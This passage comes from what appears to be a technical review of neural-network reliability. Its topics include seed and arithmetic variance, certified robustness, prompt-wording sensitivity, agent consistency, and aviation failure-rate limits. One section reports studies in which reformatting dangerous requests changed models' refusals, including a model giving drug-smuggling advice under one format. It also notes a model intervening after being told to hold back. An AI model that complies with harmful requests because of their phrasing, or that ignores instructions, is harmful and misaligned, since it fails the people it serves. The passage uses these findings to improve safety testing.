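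Chen's results also show that acceptance tests that allow small differences can miss faults. Such a test has to tolerate one rounding step, since two correct routines can differ by that much. When Chen deliberately introduced five kinds of scaling or rounding fault, four passed every check because they never changed an output by more than one step.

Exact determinism makes a network's outputs repeatable again, but it doesn't make the network less brittle, because the decision boundary stays in the same place. If a detector's detections flicker on and off in haze, they will still do so with fixed arithmetic, but in the same frames on every replay.

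Fixing the arithmetic also removes a useful warning sign. If the network gives different answers for the same saved frame on two GPUs, the frame's score is probably very close to the threshold. An engineer could find these frames by running the test set with several kinds of arithmetic before choosing one for flight.

Batch size should be less of a problem in an aircraft than on a public server. A detector that processes one frame at a time on a fixed computer always has the same batch size.

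### Moving a network to its target computer

Developers usually train a network on powerful servers and then move it to a smaller computer, where the surrounding software may prepare images differently. These differences can be much larger than a rounding error in the last digit. *SysNoise* (2023) measured their effect on more than 20 networks. The table shows the drop in performance for a ResNet-50 classifier, which had 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and for a detector built on the same design, which scored 37.4 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection.

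| What changed after training | Classifier, points lost | Detector, points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Program that decodes JPEG files (average) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Resizing method (average) | 0.75 | 1.12 |
| Resizing method (worst) | 1.69 | 3.15 |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Rounding a layer's output size up instead of down | 1.24 | 3.14 |
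| Method of enlarging pictures inside the network | not applicable | 1.66 |
| Convention for calculating box coordinates | not applicable | 2.39 |
| All of these together | 3.95 | 10.67 |

The effects do not simply add up. Switching to 8-bit integers, a form of quantisation, lowered the classifier's score by 0.06 points on its own but by 1.09 points when the other changes were already in place. Testing each change separately could miss a serious loss. The table shows only net losses, so more pictures may have changed label than its figures suggest.

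Adversarial training gave little protection and sometimes increased the losses from decoding and resizing. Choosing a JPEG decoder at random for each picture during training worked better. A ResNet-50 trained this way varied by less than 0.1 points across three decoders, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 points for networks trained with one decoder. A simpler remedy is to use the same decoding and resizing code on both computers, if the target computer can run it.

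In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer list differences between training and flight computers among the obstacles to approval. Under EASA's guidance, a change of platform requires a new impact analysis, and an earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

### Training again with another seed

Training involves many random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. A seed determines these choices, so training the same design on the same data with a different seed produces a different network.

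Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, then trained it again after changing one starting weight by a single bit, a difference of about 0.0000000005. After three passes through the training images, one network was 41% accurate and the other 31%. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

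They repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a randomly chosen weight each time. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on an average of 10.6% of test pictures, almost the same as the 10.7% for networks that differed in every random choice. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points. On ImageNet, pairs of networks disagreed on about 21% of pictures, while accuracy varied by 0.1 points. When two networks disagree on a picture, at least one is wrong, so networks with equal accuracy can fail on quite different pictures.

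Rounding differences alone had the same effect. When Summers and Dinneen fixed every random choice but let a GPU library vary its order of addition, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% of pictures. Single-layer networks were the exception, as a one-bit change to their starting weights did not alter any prediction.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) examined when training is most sensitive to small changes. They trained two copies of a network with identical random choices and changed one copy slightly at a chosen moment. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the copies to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Networks that had already been trained on another task were far more stable, though the degree varied between tasks, and longer initial training made some language models less stable.

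### Certified robustness across seeds

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested whether robustness certificates also vary between seeds. They trained ten small four-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and ten to detect frost in NASA pictures of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. They stopped training each digit network when it reached 99.4% accuracy on test pictures, and each Mars network when it reached 84%.

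They then took 100 test pictures from each data set. For each picture and network, a leading verification program had up to five minutes to prove that no change of at most $\varepsilon$ in every pixel value would alter the network's label. They counted the pictures for which the program found a proof. Unlike certified accuracy, this count can include pictures that the network labels incorrectly.

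They also checked whether a "lucky" seed, one that produced an unusually robust network, would do well on other pictures. They split the 100 pictures into two halves and correlated the networks' counts on one half with their counts on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the counts on one half exactly predicted those on the other, and a correlation of 0 that they didn't help predict them.

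| Data set | $\varepsilon$ | Pictures certified out of 100 (mean) | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
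| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified robustness at $\varepsilon=0.007$ had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap between the most and least robust networks reached 83 points. For the Mars networks, the spread was 0.198 points in accuracy and at most 11.8 points in certified robustness. Stopping training at a fixed accuracy may have reduced the spread in accuracy, but Summers and Dinneen found a similar spread of 0.046 points on MNIST.

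The 28.9-point spread occurs at the steepest part of the curve, where the mean is near the middle of its range. Between $\varepsilon=0.006$ and $0.008$, the mean count falls by about 30 pictures for every 0.001 increase in $\varepsilon$. A spread of 28.9 pictures therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the radius, or 14% of 0.007. The same calculation for the Mars networks at 0.0007 gives 13%. These differences in radius are much less dramatic than the spread in counts, but they can still determine whether a network meets a requirement for a fixed radius.

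On the digits, the seeds that had done well did well again. The correlations on the Mars pictures were weak, perhaps because the networks differed little in robustness and their counts varied mostly with the choice of pictures. If all ten networks had the same 62% chance of a certificate on every picture, their counts would still have a standard deviation of about 4.9, compared with the observed 5.9 at $\varepsilon=0.0006$. Ten networks are also too few to measure such a correlation well. The measured 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

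Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including the one on LipNeXt. The largest improvements in these papers ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are unconvincing, since changing the seed could have a larger effect. They are right to ask for repeated training, but their figures are weak evidence about those papers. Their networks were small and had ordinary training, which does not enlarge the radius. For the Mars networks, the spread exceeded all 11 published improvements only at the largest of six perturbation sizes. At the other sizes, it exceeded five or six of them. A network can also score badly because its proofs take longer than the five-minute limit.

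Networks trained for certification seem to vary less. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) compared five earlier ways of training networks for randomized smoothing, with five seeds each. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the average certified radius was between 0.5% and 4% of its mean. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) repeated another method with ten seeds, and the variation did not change the paper's main conclusions. But its main results table showed the best of the ten seeds for both MNIST networks, because the researchers had tuned the training settings on that seed. Retraining those networks with a new seed would therefore probably give a somewhat lower score.

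### What a certificate covers

A robustness certificate applies to one set of weights. If the verification program proves that a digit's label is stable for the best of Le and Cao's ten networks, the proof is valid however badly the other nine perform. A developer could therefore train ten networks and submit the most robust one. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test data. The chosen network's share of certified pictures is indeed likely to be an overestimate, but the developer can correct it by measuring the share again on new pictures, and the individual proofs remain valid.

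A claim about a training recipe (the design, data and training procedure together) needs evidence from several seeds. Even if all ten networks tested met a robustness requirement, we could say with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of seeds produce a network that meets it.

The certificate also depends on the platform, because a proof that ignores rounding may not hold on a real computer. Qin and colleagues define a repeatable system to include the weights, the number formats and the relevant parts of the hardware and software. A certificate for a flight computer should specify the same things.

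If the developers of a runway detector add pictures of one new airport and retrain it from scratch, none of the old certificates applies to the new weights. Deterministic training does not avoid this. It can reproduce the old network exactly from the old data, which helps with finding faults, but new pictures change the weights by far more than the single bit that was enough to produce a different network.

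Matching the old detector's average accuracy is weak evidence that the new one is equivalent. The new detector may miss runways that the old one found, so engineers should compare the two frame by frame and compute new certificates. They could also continue training from the old weights instead of starting again. Results from Kwok and colleagues suggest that this would usually keep the new network closer to the old one, but the engineers would have to measure how much closer.

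Averaging the outputs of several networks also makes retraining more predictable. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments, two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of pictures, but two groups of ten disagreed on 2.9%. Training a group of ten took ten times as much computation, and a flight computer would have to run all ten networks on every frame.

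## Rewording the prompts in tests of language models

People rarely ask a language model for the same thing in the same words, but a test usually presents each request, or prompt, in one fixed wording. The test's results apply to ordinary use only if the model responds in much the same way when the wording changes slightly.

### What counts as a small change

Text has no equivalent of brightening a pixel by one step. The number of changed characters is a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a request, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share only one word and ask for the same thing. A model turns its input into lists of numbers, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses the model as a mathematical function, but no distance between these lists is enough to determine whether two prompts mean the same thing.

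Researchers therefore choose families of changes that ought not to matter:

- formatting, such as capital letters, line breaks, or numbered instead of lettered options
- typing errors and abbreviations
- synonyms and complete paraphrases
- the order of answer options, or of the details in a request

Formatting changes are the easiest kind of prompt change to define exactly. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) gives a grammar for prompt formats. A format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" consists of labels, separators and spacing. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and labels, so they can differ only in capitalization, separators, spacing and the numbering style of lists.

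Paraphrases need checking because rewording a prompt can change its meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models help a living being or save an object first. One language model reworded 285 prompts, and two others independently compared each rewording with the original. The researchers dropped a rewording if either of those two models flagged a change in meaning or in the conditions of the task, which left 262. People do not always consider paraphrases fully equivalent. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators rated whether pairs of reworded instructions required the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

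A paraphrase can also make a task easier. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to work out the city.

When rewording changes a prompt's meaning, the output often should change too. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), six models' rates of safe tool use differed by 21 to 57 percentage points between system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that stressed safety and ones that encouraged tool use. Much of that difference may be obedience rather than brittleness. Steady behaviour can also look like a fault. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), GPT-5.2, acting as a programming teacher, intervened every time, even after the researchers told it to do so only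 if truly necessary.

### Early results on formatting

Sclar and colleagues tested language models from 2023 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten randomly chosen equivalent prompt formats per task. They measured the spread, which is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst formats. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. The effect persisted in larger models and when prompts included more worked examples.

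The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant, so a tester who used only one format could have been confident but wrong about which model was better. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises a later study by Mizrahi and colleagues, which found that paraphrasing prompts changed model rankings in a similar way across 20 models and 39 tasks.

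The spread between a model's highest and lowest scores depends on how many prompt formats the testers try, because an extra format can widen the spread but never narrow it. The spread across ten formats is therefore a lower limit on the spread across all equivalent formats.

### The grading objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from crude grading. In many multiple-choice tests, the testing program doesn't grade a written answer but takes the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability. A model that would have written "The answer is B" can assign a misleading probability to "B" alone, and a change of format can alter the options' probabilities without changing what the model would have written.

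Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, using no random sampling. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under probability grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model graded the written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. This grading also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, rule-based grading that recognised equivalent expressions was about as steady as the language model's grading.

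This is strong evidence against taking the early spreads at face value, since Sclar and colleagues used probability grading for their main results. They found even larger spreads when they checked whether the written output began with the expected answer, but that check is also rigid. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports the objection, because scoring each answer option by its best paraphrase narrowed the gaps between models' English and Spanish results.

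But individual answers can change even when average scores stay steady. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions in all 12 wordings. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly in every wording or incorrectly in every wording. The share was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as showing that wording has minimal impact, but the correctness of the answer changed at least once for about a quarter of the questions, even with people as graders. Gains and losses nearly cancelled in the average, as they did with the shifted pictures.

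The experiment therefore supports a claim about average accuracy on questions with known answers. It doesn't show that a user who asks a question once would have got the same answer by wording it differently, and it did not test refusals of dangerous requests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* also concerns averages. It found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models across its 262 reworded prompts.

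A language model is also an imperfect grader, especially when it has no correct answer to compare with. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two models which of two responses was better, using two equivalent sets of instructions and 20 trials of each. Both sets gave the same majority verdict on eight of ten questions for one model and seven of ten for the other. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), judges consistently labeled more replies as harmful when the instructions called them a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when equivalent instructions called them a "senior AI safety evaluator". Hua and colleagues avoided much of this problem because their judge only had to check whether an answer matched a known correct one. Two different judges gave nearly the same results.

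### Rewording harmful requests

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested whether a prompt's format affects refusals. They wrote each of 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark in 20 formats, changing details such as capital letters, separators and the introductory sentence. Eleven open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, produced 35,200 replies, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each was a proper refusal. In one case, Qwen2-7B gave advice on smuggling cocaine after one introductory sentence and refused after another.

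For most models, the overall safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst format. The largest difference was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites this result as leading models switching between refusing and complying "at rates of 5–20 percent", but the original figures are differences in average score, not switching rates. They do imply some switching. A 20-point difference on 160 requests means that at least 32 requests received different scores in the two formats, and more if some scores changed in the opposite direction.

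Chance could also produce part of the range, because the study collected only one reply per model, request and format. Suppose a model's reply is a coin toss for 18 of the 160 requests and fixed for the rest. Twenty runs in the same format would then typically produce a gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest scores. Formatting did have an effect, though, since 24% of the format pairs compared differed significantly for the median model, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The study could have measured how much of each model's range came from the format by repeating identical prompts.

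### Agents over repeated runs

An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database, so an early misreading can affect everything that follows. One common measure of an agent's reliability is the chance that it succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight attempts succeed when $k = 8$ is $0.9^8$, or about 43%.

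Testers estimate this chance from $n$ runs of each task. If $c$ of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs are successful, so the estimate for $k=2$ is 60%. The testers then average over tasks.

An agent's average success rate is not enough to predict how often it will succeed on every one of several attempts at a task. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each task, that figure falls with each added attempt. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest has the same average, but its figure stays at 90% for any number of attempts. Real agents fall between these two cases. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested a GPT-5 agent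 that succeeded in 57.6% of its runs on ordinary computer tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded three times in a row on 19% of them, but it did so on 45.4%. In a ten-run test, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and every time on about 36%, so roughly four tasks in ten had mixed results.

Some of these failures came from unclear requests. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, the three-run figure rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The new instructions added information, so this was more than a harmless rewording, but it shows that an ambiguous test can make an agent look less reliable than it is. Removing random sampling and holding the arithmetic fixed helped two smaller agents and made another worse. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered a Claude agent's three-run figure from 61.2% to 55.7%.

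Rabanser and colleagues tested reworded tasks as well as identical runs. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks: 165 general research tasks (GAIA) and 26 airline customer-service tasks (from τ-bench). Each task had five identical runs and five rewordings that imitated real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They scored repeatability as

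$$C=\text{average over tasks of }(2\hat p-1)^2,$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, and one with four successes scores 0.36. Their score for prompt robustness is the accuracy on reworded tasks divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the team's results, with $C$ ranging from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, these values mean that two identical runs had different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent. Prompt robustness ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, so rewording the prompts reduced the most sensitive agent's accuracy by about a quarter. Most agents were less affected by deliberately injected tool failures than by rewording. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only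 slightly more consistent.

The robustness score compares averages, so it too can miss changes on individual tasks. The agent with the highest prompt robustness, 0.96, was also the least consistent across identical runs. A weak agent can also score well. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a prompt robustness of 1.00 on the airline tasks, where the model succeeded only 20.5% of the time.

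Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a misreading can compound more in GAIA's open-ended tasks. Grading may also contribute, since GAIA requires an answer that matches the reference almost exactly, and a model may respond to a casually worded question with a casually worded answer that doesn't match. The airline benchmark checks the final state of a database, so this second explanation hardly applies there.

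Repeated runs remain inconsistent on more recent benchmarks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each of five agent configurations five times on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the configuration, the results for 18% to 46% of tasks changed among "pass", "partial" and "fail" over the five identical runs.

### What a safety test should report

The choice of wordings matters most when a test decides whether a model can be deployed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act includes benchmarks in several key provisions. Running a fixed prompt set once tests one wording of each request and one reply to it. Suppose a model complies with 2% of the wordings of every dangerous request. A tester who runs 160 requests once would expect about three failures. If the outcomes are independent, a user who tries 20 wordings of one request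 has a 33% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that benchmark results, unlike car crash test results, do not carry over to untested cases. They conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all. Their data do not require so strong a conclusion, because testers can measure how much results vary with the wording of the prompt, and reporting this variation makes a test more informative.

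A safety test should therefore use many checked wordings of each request and publish the distribution of scores across them. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for two useful summaries. With $N$ requests, $M$ wordings and $s_{i,m}=1$ for a safe reply,

$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_{i,m},\qquad \text{worst case}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_m s_{i,m}.$$

If a model refuses a request in 19 of 20 wordings, that request scores 0.95 on average and 0 in the worst case. The average describes ordinary use, and the worst case is closer to what a persistent user can achieve. Like accuracy under attack, the worst-case score can fall but not rise as testers try more wordings, so they have to state how many they used. They should also repeat some prompts word for word to separate the effect of wording from chance.

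Replies to different wordings of the same request tend to agree, so treating them as independent makes error bars too small. Suppose a model always refuses 80% of 160 requests and never refuses the rest, whatever the wording. Testing each request in 20 wordings gives 3,200 replies, and treating these as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for the refusal rate. The correct figure is 3.2 points, because the test contains only 160 independent requests, and reducing it would require adding requests rather than wordings.

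*MinorBench* (2025) measures how often models refuse 299 requests for content unsuitable for children, under four system prompts. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of the requests under one prompt (95% interval 2.3% to 6.7%) and 97.0% under another. The interval covers uncertainty about the requests but not the choice of system prompt, so results need both error bars and a breakdown by prompt.

A test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests also needs a matching test on harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first. According to *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), system prompts mainly change how readily models refuse, and have less effect on how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

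Levy and Perl propose that a regulator decide before the test how much variation in phrasing and formatting a system must withstand. A laboratory could publish the permitted kinds of rewording and randomly generate new examples for each test. Developers could then prepare for the kinds of variation but not for the exact prompts.

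## What finite testing can show about a required failure rate

A laboratory can run only a finite number of tests, however widely it varies them. Whether that number is enough depends on how often the system is allowed to fail. The rules for large aeroplanes come with a very low limit on the failure rate.

### One in a billion flight hours

The European rules for large aeroplanes (CS-25) and the American ones (part 25 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, or FAR) both cover system failures in paragraph 25.1309. The paragraph deals with failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft caused by failures or mistakes, such as a landing system steering the aircraft to a point beside the runway without warning the pilots.

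The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on the American rule, grades failure conditions by severity. A catastrophic condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must not result from a single failure, and it must be "extremely improbable", which means it is not expected to occur during the operating life of all aircraft of that type. This corresponds to an average probability of about one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour. EASA uses the same terms.

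The figure goes back to the British aviation authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or one in ten million flight hours. It then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each one in a billion. The figure rests on round numbers, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for accident rates. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

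A limit this low can make sense for a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. At $10^{-9}$ per hour, one critical system among many still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across the fleet.

If a failure can happen only in one phase of flight, the FAA's guidance applies the limit to each flight instead of averaging the risk over flight hours. For a runway detector, catastrophic guidance errors are therefore allowed on at most about one landing in a billion, regardless of how long the flights are. Under the same guidance, if the aircraft's design allows for a particular kind of bad weather, the developer should usually assume that the aircraft is in it. A detector approved for landings in fog therefore has to meet the limit in fog, even if fog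 is rare.

### A rate for the aircraft, a level for its software

Engineers can measure how often a pump or a computer chip breaks and combine such rates into a failure probability for the whole system, but software does not wear out. The FAA classifies a programming mistake as an error, which can cause a failure but is not itself a failure. The probability figures apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards.

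For errors, developers rely on development assurance, a planned and checked process that becomes stricter as the possible harm increases. The FAA's reason is that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list all its states, or impractical, because there are too many. Software gets a level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety.

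When Airbus objected to a proposed change in EASA's guidance, EASA explained that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, such as level A. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, includes a warning, quoted by Lohn, that the likelihood of an error in software "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". A team that completes every level A activity has good reasons to trust its program, but it has not measured a failure rate of $10^{-9}$.

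Littlewood and Strigini objected that, under this arrangement, the authorities require a very low failure probability and, since nobody can prove it, accept other, insufficient evidence. Levy and Perl defend the aviation approach by its results, writing that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software did what its requirements specified, but the FAA's definition of a development error includes mistakes in requirements.

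### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a developer wants to demonstrate the rate by testing alone. If the true rate is $\lambda$ failures per hour, the chance of $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This chance falls to 5% at

$$\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ hours without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$ per hour. The table is based on ten test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year.

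| Failure condition | Highest allowed rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with ten test aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 30 years |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,000 years |
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 300,000 years |

One failure during the test raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the developer would need 4.7 billion hours of testing instead of 3 billion. If the developer corrects the software after a failure, the count strictly speaking has to start again, because the corrected program is a different one.

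Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different route. They treated the failure rate as unknown and started from a formula that represents complete ignorance of it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

With $t=t_0$ this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for a billion hours is about one in a million. A tester who has good reasons to trust the program can start from a more favourable formula. But the tester essentially has to expect a million hours of failure-free work before a 1,000-hour test in order to expect it afterward.

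### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the usual ways of avoiding such a long test. They used a stricter target, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would fail once in ten billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

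Another approach is to extrapolate from how much the program improves as its developers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli used an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six removals. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large real systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Even one fault that rare would produce a failure rate more than 20 times the limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour.

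Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

$$3\times(10^{-6})^2=3\times10^{-12}.$$

At one input a second, this gives about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, which is close to the target even though the versions are ordinary. But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. In a well-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every programmer. Butler and Finelli add that testers cannot justify the assumption by experiment. To show that shared failures are rare enough, they would have to wait for those failures to appear, which takes as long as testing the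 whole system.

A developer's history does not help much either. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ past projects, and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success in the next project at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

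Simulation has made much larger tests possible since 1993. Suppose an approach lasts 150 seconds, or 900 frames at six frames a second. Three billion simulated approaches would then contain 2.7 trillion frames. If a graphics processor can render and check 100 frames a second, 1,000 processors could finish in about ten months, which would be expensive but possible.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers make very long tests feasible. That leaves doubt about whether the simulated world is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. Realism is a serious problem for neural networks. For example, a runway detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on pictures from one simulator did poorly on pictures from every other source.

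Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence someone is willing to pay for. They were correcting a common misreading that they had set a fixed limit, often given as $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ per use.

### From hours to camera frames

A limit per hour or per landing has to become a limit per picture before anyone can compare it with a network's test score. Butler and Finelli give the usual conversion. If a system processes $K$ inputs an hour for $t$ hours, and may fail with probability $P$ in that time, the allowed failure probability per input is about

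$$p\approx\frac{P}{Kt}.$$

If the limit is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and the network receives ten inputs a second, the allowed failure probability per input, $p$, is $2.8\times10^{-15}$. For a landing with 900 frames and the same limit, $p$ is about $10^{-12}$.

This formula assumes that every input has the same chance of failure, that failures are independent, and that one failure is enough to cause the accident. None of these assumptions suits a camera on an approach. Errors in Daedalean's runway outlines, for example, tended to last for about 20 frames.

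Correlation between errors can make the requirement per frame easier or harder to meet. Suppose a single wrong frame can cause an accident, and wrong frames come in runs of 20. Each run is then one dangerous event instead of 20, so the network may have 20 times as many wrong frames as the formula allows. Suppose instead that the landing system fails only if the detector misses the runway in 12 frames in a row. If the detector is 99% accurate per frame and its misses are independent, the chance that a given frame starts such a run is $0.01^{12}$, or $10^{-24}$. If its accuracy is the same but each miss has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance is $0.01\times0.8^{11}$, or about one in 1,200.

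Correlation between frames also reduces the evidence in a test. A team that records a million frames without an error has flown only about 1,100 approaches, and the frames of one approach share a runway, a sky and a camera. The $3/n$ rule supports the claim that fewer than 0.27% of such approaches contain an error. The team can't justify a limit of three errors in a million frames, because that would require all the frames to be independent.

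### Network errors and safety levels

In 2020, Lohn compared the error rates of leading networks with the failure rates that several industries associate with their safety levels. In aviation, these run from $10^{-3}$ per hour at level D to $10^{-9}$ at level A. The most demanding level for cars corresponds to about $10^{-8}$. For systems that people use only occasionally, IEC 61508 specifies failure rates per use, from one in ten at its lowest level to one in 10,000 at its highest.

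The best ImageNet classifiers of the time put the right label first for just under 90% of pictures. Even when Lohn accepted any answer with the right label in the network's top five, the error rate was above 1%, which met only the lowest level for failures per use. The gap was far wider for continuous use, where a network that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997, or one error in about 36 million images, to reach even aviation's level D.

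Little has changed on this benchmark. In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the best ordinary classifier reached 91.0% accuracy, so its error rate is still about three million times too high. But some of the remaining errors come from pictures with wrong or debatable labels, and telling a runway from a field is easier than telling 1,000 kinds of object apart. This calculation also counts every misclassified picture as a system failure. Lohn acknowledges that safety levels apply to whole functions and that a system can be more reliable than its parts. The car industry's rules, for instance, allow two sufficiently independent components with a middle safety level to share a function that requires the highest level.

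The larger change since 2020 is that systems built around neural networks now have long operating records of their own.

### What 270 million driverless miles can bound

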